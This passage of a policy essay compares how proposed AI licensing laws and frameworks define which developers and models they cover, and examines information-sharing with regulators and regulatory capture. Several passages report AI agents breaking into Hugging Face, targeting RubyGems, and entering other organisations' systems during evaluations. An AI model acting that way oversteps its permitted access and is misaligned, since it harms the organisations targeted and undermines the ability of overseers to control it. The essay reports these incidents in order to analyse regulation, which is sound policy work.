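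The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It combines the revenue and spending of affiliates so that a company can't split itself up to stay below a tier, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary the company owns directly. SB 53 avoids this by covering control "directly or indirectly".

All of this may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She released an outline on 19 November but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

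The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Its coverage tests all have to be met together:

- The system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at prevailing US cloud prices.
- The company operates the system and makes it available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
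- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the preceding calendar year.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computing as hardware gets cheaper. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If a dollar buys twice as much computing after two years, the same sum pays for 2.9 × 10^26. The limit on operations rises even though better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer of them. Because the bill refers to the prevailing price, a model might also stop being covered while it is still in use, because training it again would cost less than the threshold.

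The revenue test has a similar timing problem. A model released in March 2027 earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading even the best-selling new model isn't covered in its first year. The department might avoid this by treating successive models as one technology.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but that breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill does require the department to update the definitions of the covered companies and systems every year. This power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act, and a court might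 question whether Congress meant to delegate so much of the decision.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework the company published in June 2026. Under the framework, a developer of very large models is covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Because either is enough, a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI research and sells nothing would be covered, but it wouldn't count as large under SB 53 and would stay in the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act. The draft's power to block a model is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

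One federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, defines its subject by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of its criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the first would arguably cover coding assistants that AI researchers already use. Requiring a system to meet all of them might make the ban come too late, since the last describes a system that people have already failed to control.

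The clearest proposal for licensing came from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is a framework and not yet a bill. Every AI company would need a charter, modelled on those of national banks, and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on the rest. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

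Jayapal's framework doesn't define "AI company". Its $1 billion figure determines who grants the charter, not who needs one, so it doesn't exclude small firms. It is unclear whether a hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its records would need a charter. This ambiguity matters more than it would for a reporting duty, because a company without a charter couldn't operate. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, another proposal close to licensing, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the bill's requirements, and set a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

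### Why drafters turned to company size

SB 1047's threshold depended only on the model. Two years later, most of the leading American measures had thresholds that depended on both the model and the company, partly because including the company keeps the heavier duties on a few firms even as the number of models grows. An analysis cited on JD Supra, a legal news site, projects around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

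Ball and Ramakrishnan want to go further and let the company test decide who is covered. They accept that laws often rely on proxies, but think compute is a bad one and is getting harder to define. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved version, the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, the law has to specify whether running the model is also training. If a covered model discovers a better architecture, someone has to decide whether a small model built on that discovery is also covered. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another.

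They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. That would be harmful while the public depends largely on developers for knowledge about these models. A rule that covers the company regardless of what its tests find removes this reason.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger doesn't belong to a single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to vet its staff. It may also have a powerful agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially risky alone, but someone with access to both could combine them. They compare this with finance, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial firms as firms. By contrast, regulators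 approve drugs one at a time, and a drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would work for a licence to train, since a company knows its budget before a training run begins. They also expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

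The clause still needs to define what the money is for. In the sample, the research must have the express or foreseeable aim of producing models with adaptability or reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition. Two companies with the same budget could dispute whether their research has that aim, and each would have a reason to describe its work modestly. The FRONTIER Act more simply counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company classifies it in its accounts. Ball separately drafted a statute that sets a threshold for reach at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. A regulator could check this easily, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users, as would Marcus's 2023 proposal.

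A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan rightly point out that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that a small company can build or distil a dangerous model. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a rule for big companies may not be adequate, though they think it would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would pose distinctive risks. For smaller developers, they suggest hardening critical infrastructure against AI attacks and admit that they have no very good answer. A small company building such a model isn't a remote possibility, because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling fast. Spending thresholds,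 like compute thresholds, go out of date for the same reason.

### Four developers

The following invented developers show how these differences work out. Compute costs use the 2024 prices from earlier.

- **A large laboratory** trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $350 million. It earned $12 billion last year, mostly from this model, and has spent $20 billion on AI in three years.
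- **A rich firm** earns $30 billion a year from other products and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Its engineers get excellent results from a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, which cost about $6 million.
- **A start-up** trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $140 million. It earned $30 million last year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years.
- **A modifier** with ten employees downloads a model that another company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It fine-tunes the model for hacking with 3 × 10^23 operations and earns $2 million a year.

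| Test | Large laboratory | Rich firm | Start-up | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Only if the Commission designates the model | Covered | Probably not |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered as large | No | Covered, with fewer duties | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Highest tier | No | Lowest tier | Arguable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Covered | Probably not | No | No |
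| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| National AI Charter framework | Almost certainly | Unclear | Almost certainly | Unclear |

All the tests cover large laboratories, so they differ mainly in which other developers they cover. Anthropic's framework and the AI Kill Switch Act cover only developers that meet both a model test and a company test. This exempts a rich firm that meets only the company test and a start-up that meets only the model test. Requiring developers to meet only one of the tests would cover both, but it would also cover any rich firm that spends heavily on harmless AI and any start-up with a large but harmless model.

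Company size is a poor reason to exempt a model from a licence meant to prevent catastrophes. The start-up's model used twice the compute of the 10^26 threshold, and someone who steals it can do as much damage as if a bigger company had trained it. There is still a case for sparing the start-up some duties, because a licence that costs $20 million would take two-thirds of its annual revenue but less than 0.2% of the large laboratory's. Size seems a reasonable way to decide how much auditing a developer should pay for.

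Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause definitely covers the rich firm. The EU could cover the firm by designating its model, but probably after release. New York's December 2025 text might have covered the model if the firm had trained it on a frontier model's output, because the compute cost more than $5 million. If training had used 6 × 10^24 operations, the compute would have cost about $4 million and the text would not have applied. New York's original draft set no minimum cost for distilled models, so it would have covered both versions, but it would also have covered a student's weekend project.

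SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training toward a modified model's total compute, so the hacking model is over 10^26 operations. But SB 53 also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, and the modifier used only 0.2% as much as the original developer. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using the required compute. It doesn't clearly require that the entity supplied all of that compute, so it may cover the modifier.

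On the broader reading, whoever modified the downloaded model for hacking would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents, which seems right. But a business that adjusted the same model to write product descriptions and offered it to customers would have the same duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill tells the Under Secretary to define which modifications are substantial, but only for deciding when a frontier model needs a new assessment, not who counts as its developer.

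## What do developers know that governments need?

The four invented developers were easy to sort because their figures were given. A real regulator has to obtain such figures, and for many of them the developer is the only complete source. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated company knows more than the regulator about what is being regulated. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI Model Registries* that governments have to rely on whatever developers choose to tell them.

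The gap between what developers and governments knew about large models was widening when Smith offered governments Microsoft's "specialized knowledge". Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, point out that developers used to publish the compute and design of their large models. Two months before Smith's offer, OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Smith didn't specify what Microsoft's knowledge included. It could cover at least six kinds of information, some of which are much easier to check than others.

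### Six kinds of knowledge

Developers know the compute, data, architecture and cost of their training runs. These facts determine whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold. If several developers report their planned runs, a legislature can work out how many models a given threshold would cover. Outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware, but they can see much less of the data and architecture.

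A regulator can check reported compute fairly easily, because the two ways of counting operations have to agree. Suppose a developer calculates from a model's parameters and training tokens that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and reports that figure. The cluster of 10,000 chips from the earlier example, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 110 days to do this. If the cloud provider billed for 160 days, the regulator can ask what the chips did for the other 50, which is long enough for another 1.7 × 10^25 operations. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or experiments.

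A developer also knows how much its methods have improved, and so how capable a model it can now train with a given amount of compute. The regulator needs this to set a compute threshold and decide how fast to lower it. Outsiders have to infer the improvement from released models, which is partly why the estimate by Ho and colleagues ranged from 1× to 50× a year. The developer can measure it by training small models with its old and new methods. If the old method needs 10^22 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^21, the gain is fourfold, and a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations might now match what used to take 10^26.

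A regulator with the code could repeat that comparison for less than $10,000 of computing at 2024 prices. But a gain in small runs may not hold at full scale, and the code may be among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Developers' internal forecasts of the next model's abilities matter most for a licence to train, and for deciding when to revise the threshold. Outsiders can extrapolate from published scores, but they don't know what the developer plans to change. A regulator can't check a forecast when it arrives, but could ask for it before training starts, compare it with the finished model, and learn over several models whose forecasts to trust. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could foresee all the abilities of larger models, so some forecasts will probably be poor, and governments may be asking for knowledge that nobody has.

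Unreleased test results, and the elicitation methods behind them, help a regulator decide which tasks a capability threshold should use, where to put the pass mark, and how hard testers should have to try. Outsiders can't estimate these results before release without access to the model. Afterwards they can run their own tests, but often only on the version with safeguards. Mulani and Whittlestone want developers to report every evaluation they ran, how large the effort was and who took part. Otherwise, a developer that ran thirty tests could report only the twenty-five reassuring ones. With the full list, government testers could rerun a sample, using the same version of the model and the same harness.

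Incidents and misuse show whether models cause the harms that the threshold is meant to prevent, and whether models below it cause them too. Outsiders find some of these incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

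Other incidents are much easier to find in the developer's own logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. If each case was a single run, an auditor who sampled 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Victims' records are a better check than random sampling. For example, a regulator could compare OpenAI's logs with the about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from the attack.

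A developer's security practices matter more for a licence's conditions than for its threshold, but weak security strengthens the case for licensing training as well as release. Outsiders see very little of these practices, and a written description is weak evidence, so a regulator would want to inspect them and hire people to try to break in.

### Facts, advice and decisions

Smith left it to governments to define the threshold, but he didn't say whether the "help" he offered meant supplying facts, recommending where the threshold should go, or both.

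Suppose a developer reports that novices complete a hazardous laboratory task 5% of the time with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations, and 20% of the time with one trained on 10^26. People could accept these figures and still disagree about the threshold. Those who find 5% intolerable would set it at 3 × 10^25 or lower, while those more worried about delaying medical research might accept 5% and choose 10^26. They would be disagreeing about how much risk the public should bear and what it should give up to avoid it, and training large models doesn't make a company an authority on either question. The developer knows what a licence would cost its own business, but its smaller rivals and the hospitals that might use the model know more about how licensing would affect them.

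Making the decision also requires legal authority, which developers don't have, however much they know. Drug regulation keeps these roles fairly distinct. The manufacturer supplies trial results and argues for approval, and the regulator decides.

The roles are harder to keep separate when officials can't interpret the facts themselves. If a developer submits its evidence with a recommended threshold, and nobody in the government can work out a different one, the official decision is close to a formality. A developer's choice of facts can also act as advice, for example when it reports a model's average score on a set of dangerous tasks but leaves out the highest score. A regulator could reduce both problems by first collecting the facts from every developer in a fixed format, then inviting developers and others to give advice in public. A separate objection is that developers have too strong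 an interest in the answer to advise at all.

### What Microsoft shared

In October 2023, five months after the offer, Microsoft answered a UK government request for information about the company's safety practices. Microsoft (2023) again backed licensing and wanted licence holders and regulators to exchange information regularly. It also disclosed that Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. A joint Deployment Safety Board, which had already reviewed GPT-4, carries out these reviews under a process that dates from 2021.

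This was highly relevant to the offer, because Smith had described a capability threshold as a matter for further research. But Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't give the thresholds, so the British government couldn't copy them into a law. Microsoft also referred the government to OpenAI's separate reply for details of how OpenAI develops its models. Much of the specialised knowledge about GPT-4 belonged to OpenAI, and Microsoft presumably couldn't share it without OpenAI's agreement. Without that agreement, Microsoft could still supply knowledge of the computers and of how the model behaved in Microsoft's own products.

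Microsoft's later *Frontier Governance Framework* is more useful to a drafter because it describes the company's danger levels, though it gives no pass marks. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss figures, the kind of sharing that Smith had asked of other developers. Judging by these documents, Microsoft partly kept its promise, mostly by describing its procedures. It may have told governments more in private.

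### Channels that depend on consent

A voluntary briefing is quick and needs no new law. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' hacking incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission later judged the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews.

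A company also chooses what to tell a regulator, and even a legal duty to report leaves it some choice. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on RubyGems, or on a German-language website that its agents had used as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

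Developers also share information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to exchange good practice and support safety research. According to Microsoft, by that October the forum had produced case studies on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and was developing guidance on how to disclose dangerous capabilities. Developers could use a forum like this to agree on how to count the compute of a mixture-of-experts model, but they are less likely to share information about their next models because they are rivals.

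Testing agreements let a government examine a model directly. Three leading developers promised the UK early access in 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. The UK's institute used its simulated cyberattack to measure Claude Mythos Preview's ability, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's figures.

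Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access to a model can't replace written reports. Developers run some evaluations that the government lacks the staff or skill to run. Nobody can learn a model's training compute by using it. Developers can also report before a model is finished, which makes reports more useful for deciding whether to license training.

Mulani and Whittlestone therefore proposed that developers voluntarily send the UK government a report at least a month before a training run, updates during it, another report a month before deployment, and a final one after deployment. The reports would include test results, the compute and training time used, the number and type of chips, and the chips' networking, location and provider. With the provider's name, the government would know whom to ask about those 50 unexplained days. They hoped the reports would help standards bodies develop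 compute and capability benchmarks for classifying models in law. The British request that Microsoft answered in October 2023 covered nine areas of company practice instead, which is useful background, but a regulator can't use it to learn when the next large run will begin.

### Registries and compulsory requests

A model registry is a central database in which developers have to enter their models. McKernon and colleagues propose one for each country, compatible with the others. Developers would register a model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

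- the model's size, and a general description of its architecture and functions
- the compute used in training, retraining and post-training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data, and the hardware used
- test results and how the developer obtained them
- security standards and how the developer monitors the model after release

Fines would be a percentage of the developer's turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the EU's chemicals register, which covers substances that a supplier makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. They want the registry to stay minimal, with no licensing requirements.

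Even so, a registry could help legislators design a licence. After a few years, officials could try rival definitions on its entries, counting how many models each would cover and how many of those had done worryingly well on tests of dangerous ability. But a registry needs its own threshold. McKernon and colleagues would set it just above the models deployed by September 2024, so a small biology tool would probably never appear, and officials would learn nothing about the models the registry left out. As with other reporting duties, the threshold for a registry could be lower than the one for licensing.

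The EU already has the power to demand information from developers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after that power took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese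 firms received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that companies risk fines for misleading answers, and that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. In October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no penalty.

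The questions that Virkkunen described concern how developers meet their duties. They don't appear to cover efficiency gains or forecasts, which would help the Commission most in deciding whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. The Commission's power to request information may not cover these either, since according to Mondaq it applies to documents and other information needed to show compliance with a developer's duties under the Act. A model's training compute should qualify, because it helps determine which duties apply. But a developer could reasonably object to handing over research results to help the Commission set a future threshold. A licensing law could avoid this dispute by explicitly allowing the regulator to collect information for reviewing the threshold.

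It is also unclear whether the Act covers models in testing, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises about the hacking incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and experts cited by Hardwareluxx doubt that it applies to these cases. According to a Commission official, it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission can't compel developers to answer questions about the testing period, when their advantage in knowledge is greatest.

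### What gets in the way

A trade secret is valuable only while it stays secret, and each regulator that holds a copy adds to the risk of a leak. The AI Act obliges the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential, but a developer may still worry about mistakes and theft. The worry is greater for a training recipe, which could save a rival months, than for the total number of operations used in training, which would help a rival little. The regulator can often ask for the result without the recipe. In the efficiency example, it needs to know that the gain was fourfold, and its staff could check this on the developer's premises without taking the code away.

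Some shared information would also be dangerous if it leaked. An account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen is close to a set of instructions, and an office that held such accounts from every leading developer would attract spies. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials see the unredacted reports. They would also have developers and officials agree on rules for passing information on, similar to the Traffic Light Protocol that US cybersecurity officials use. These restrictions protect the information but make it harder for other experts to criticise a threshold based on it.

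Competition law limits how rival developers can cooperate. If several agreed among themselves not to train models above a certain size, or exchanged plans for their next models, an antitrust authority might treat it as collusion to slow the market or shut out smaller firms. But US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. A shared proposal for a licensing threshold is therefore fairly safe, while a private agreement to observe it before the government adopts it might not be. Developers can avoid most of the problem by reporting separately to the government, but the regulator would then have to reconcile their methods, which is another reason for a fixed format.

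Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for alarming results, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about capability triggers. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how the government will use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. They also warn that compulsion may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. Their suggestions suit a voluntary scheme better than a licensing law. A licensing authority can't promise to disregard a result that puts a model over the threshold, so it would have to require the tests.

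Governments also need staff who can understand the information developers send them. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that a policy manager and two subject-matter experts could run their pilot. The EU's task is much bigger. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. That would be about four models for each of the 40 safety staff, or about one each for a staff of 160. Many of these models will be old or similar to one another, so the workload should be lighter than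 these ratios suggest, but a single evaluation report can take days to read properly.

The AI Office is trying to rely less on what developers tell it. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. These environments would help with evaluation results more than with training facts or forecasts. Practice in running tests would also help officials notice sooner when a developer's reassuring score comes from weak testing, such as ten attempts with a poor harness.

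## Should companies help to set a threshold that binds them?

Until governments can test the most advanced models themselves, they will have to set thresholds mostly with facts from the companies those thresholds will bind. This risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes a rule to serve itself instead of the public. But a regulator that avoids the industry altogether will probably write a bad rule.

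### The case for asking them

Officials who have never trained a model will make avoidable mistakes. They might count only pre-training compute, not knowing that developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and so miss the models they most wanted to cover. Or they might count every run that crashed and restarted, so that a developer needs a licence only because its chips were unreliable. Any developer could quickly warn them about both problems.

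Regulators also normally consult the companies they regulate, since US agencies generally have to invite and consider comments before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studies regulatory capture, but still accepts that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise.

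A regulator that shut out AI companies would still face other interested parties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of schools, healthcare providers, banks, lawyers and media companies, among others. A professional body whose members fear competition from AI might want a very low threshold, and would probably justify it on safety grounds.

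### Two defensible numbers

A company gains from a threshold that burdens its rivals or spares its own models, and it can get one without lying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, and that these companies have their own interests.

Suppose tests show that models trained with 10^26 operations can give dangerous help with a pathogen, and the regulator wants a margin for later improvements. Heim and Koessler estimated that such improvements can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Dividing 10^26 by 5 gives a threshold of 2 × 10^25, and dividing it by 20 gives 5 × 10^24. Both thresholds are reasonable. As before, a licence costs $20 million.

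| Invented developer | Training compute | Licence needed at 2 × 10^25? | Licence needed at 5 × 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Challenger | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Open-model start-up | 8 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| University | 10^24 | No | No |

The market leader needs a licence either way, so the lower threshold costs it nothing extra but costs each of its two competitors $20 million. The challenger would prefer the higher one. Suppose both companies have run a dozen experiments on how much later training improves a model, and the gains in each set are spread fairly evenly between fivefold and twentyfold. The leader submits its four largest gains and the challenger submits its four smallest. Every number is accurate, but a regulator who hears from only one company gets a consistent, well-documented case for the threshold that company prefers.

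The leader's threshold might still be the better one. If a missed model could help someone kill thousands of people, the cautious choice is to divide by 20, and an official would be wrong to reject that figure because the leader proposed it. The leader's interest is a good reason to ask for its other eight experiments, but it isn't evidence of what they will show.

A company can also keep its model below the threshold by influencing how compute is counted, which attracts less attention than the number itself. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, the model was above the EU's threshold if all its parameters were counted and below it if only the active ones were. The developer of such a model could publicly accept 10^25 and ask for a small change to the definition of "training compute".

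### Barriers to entry and open models

In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman and Smith called for licensing, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against it in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the most advanced models, and said the lobbying for it could be seen as regulatory capture. They added that if the lobbying succeeded, these companies would have more power in later debates because they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. That power would affect every revision of the threshold, since few people outside the licensed companies would have recent experience of building the models it covered.

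They also argued that concentration makes AI less safe. If thousands of apps use the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. And if many employers use that model to screen applicants, they may all reject the same person.

Their other main objection was that governments couldn't enforce licensing. Malicious developers would ignore it, and as training got cheaper, catching them would take increasingly draconian surveillance of data centres. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which its developer had trained on 384 chips in 60 days. They estimated the cost at under $1 million, though the hourly prices they quote imply $0.8 million to $2.3 million before any bulk discount. They thought a licensing threshold would gain a few years at most.

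The arguments about enforcement and competition are hard to combine, because a rule that developers can easily ignore won't keep many rivals out. Both could still hold if law-abiding start-ups left the market while criminals and foreign laboratories carried on, which would be about the worst result licensing could have. A delay of a few years might be worthwhile if people used the time to strengthen their defences.

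The effect on competition depends heavily on the threshold. Training Falcon took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, by the hardware formula and assuming 40% utilisation. A threshold of 10^26 is 400 times higher, so Falcon's developer wouldn't have needed a licence. The barrier to entry becomes serious if the regulator keeps lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. A $20 million licence adds 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but it makes a $1 million run 21 times as expensive.

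Even a well-chosen threshold would favour companies that sell access to closed models, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, if it treated open and closed models alike. Smith wanted licence holders to monitor their models after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but a developer that publishes the weights mostly can't. Exempting open models from monitoring would be fairer to their developers, but it would weaken the licence for the models that developers control least.

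Neel Guha and colleagues also warned that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources and consolidate market power. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, adds that there is no self-evident or value-neutral way to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working definition, and that doing so is sometimes not technically feasible. If so, companies can't supply the definition as a neutral technical service. They favour incident reports and third-party audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check the industry's claims without needing drastically more capacity.

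Other critics thought the proposal covered too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing especially insufficient if it applied only to efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Altman had suggested.

Some supporters of licensing had no models to sell, so a wish to keep out competitors can't explain their position. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, joined the youth group Encode Justice in backing a tiered federal regime similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's. Costly safety rules, even worthwhile ones, usually favour big companies to some extent.

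### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A company that talks officials into a good threshold therefore hasn't captured them. The definition is sensible, but it means people who disagree about the right threshold will also disagree about whether capture has happened.

They interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. They most often chose these:

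| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as deciding which risks and measures officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status, including deference to technical expertise | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

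Several of these bear directly on setting a threshold. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics. A debate about mixture-of-experts models or utilisation rates is entirely of this kind. Only one interviewee raised information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess.

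Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, including an effort to raise its compute threshold so that it covered fewer models. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully and so had little to protect. That reason is weaker now, since Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is true at the frontier but not for a start-up that can match last year's models cheaply.

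The study's sample is small and not random, the table may have prompted some of the answers, and the counts record what experts considered important, not how much any policy changed. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against that conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is less cautious and counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The argument they most often found in support of capture was that regulation stifles innovation, which also suggests that companies push for weaker rules more often than for stricter ones.

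Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

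The study finds little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators with information. But it measures citations, and the facts that matter most for a threshold are often unpublished. A developer could report the compute for its next model, or an alarming test result, without citing anything. The study also doesn't cover private meetings, where industry has a large advantage. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

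### OpenAI's changing position

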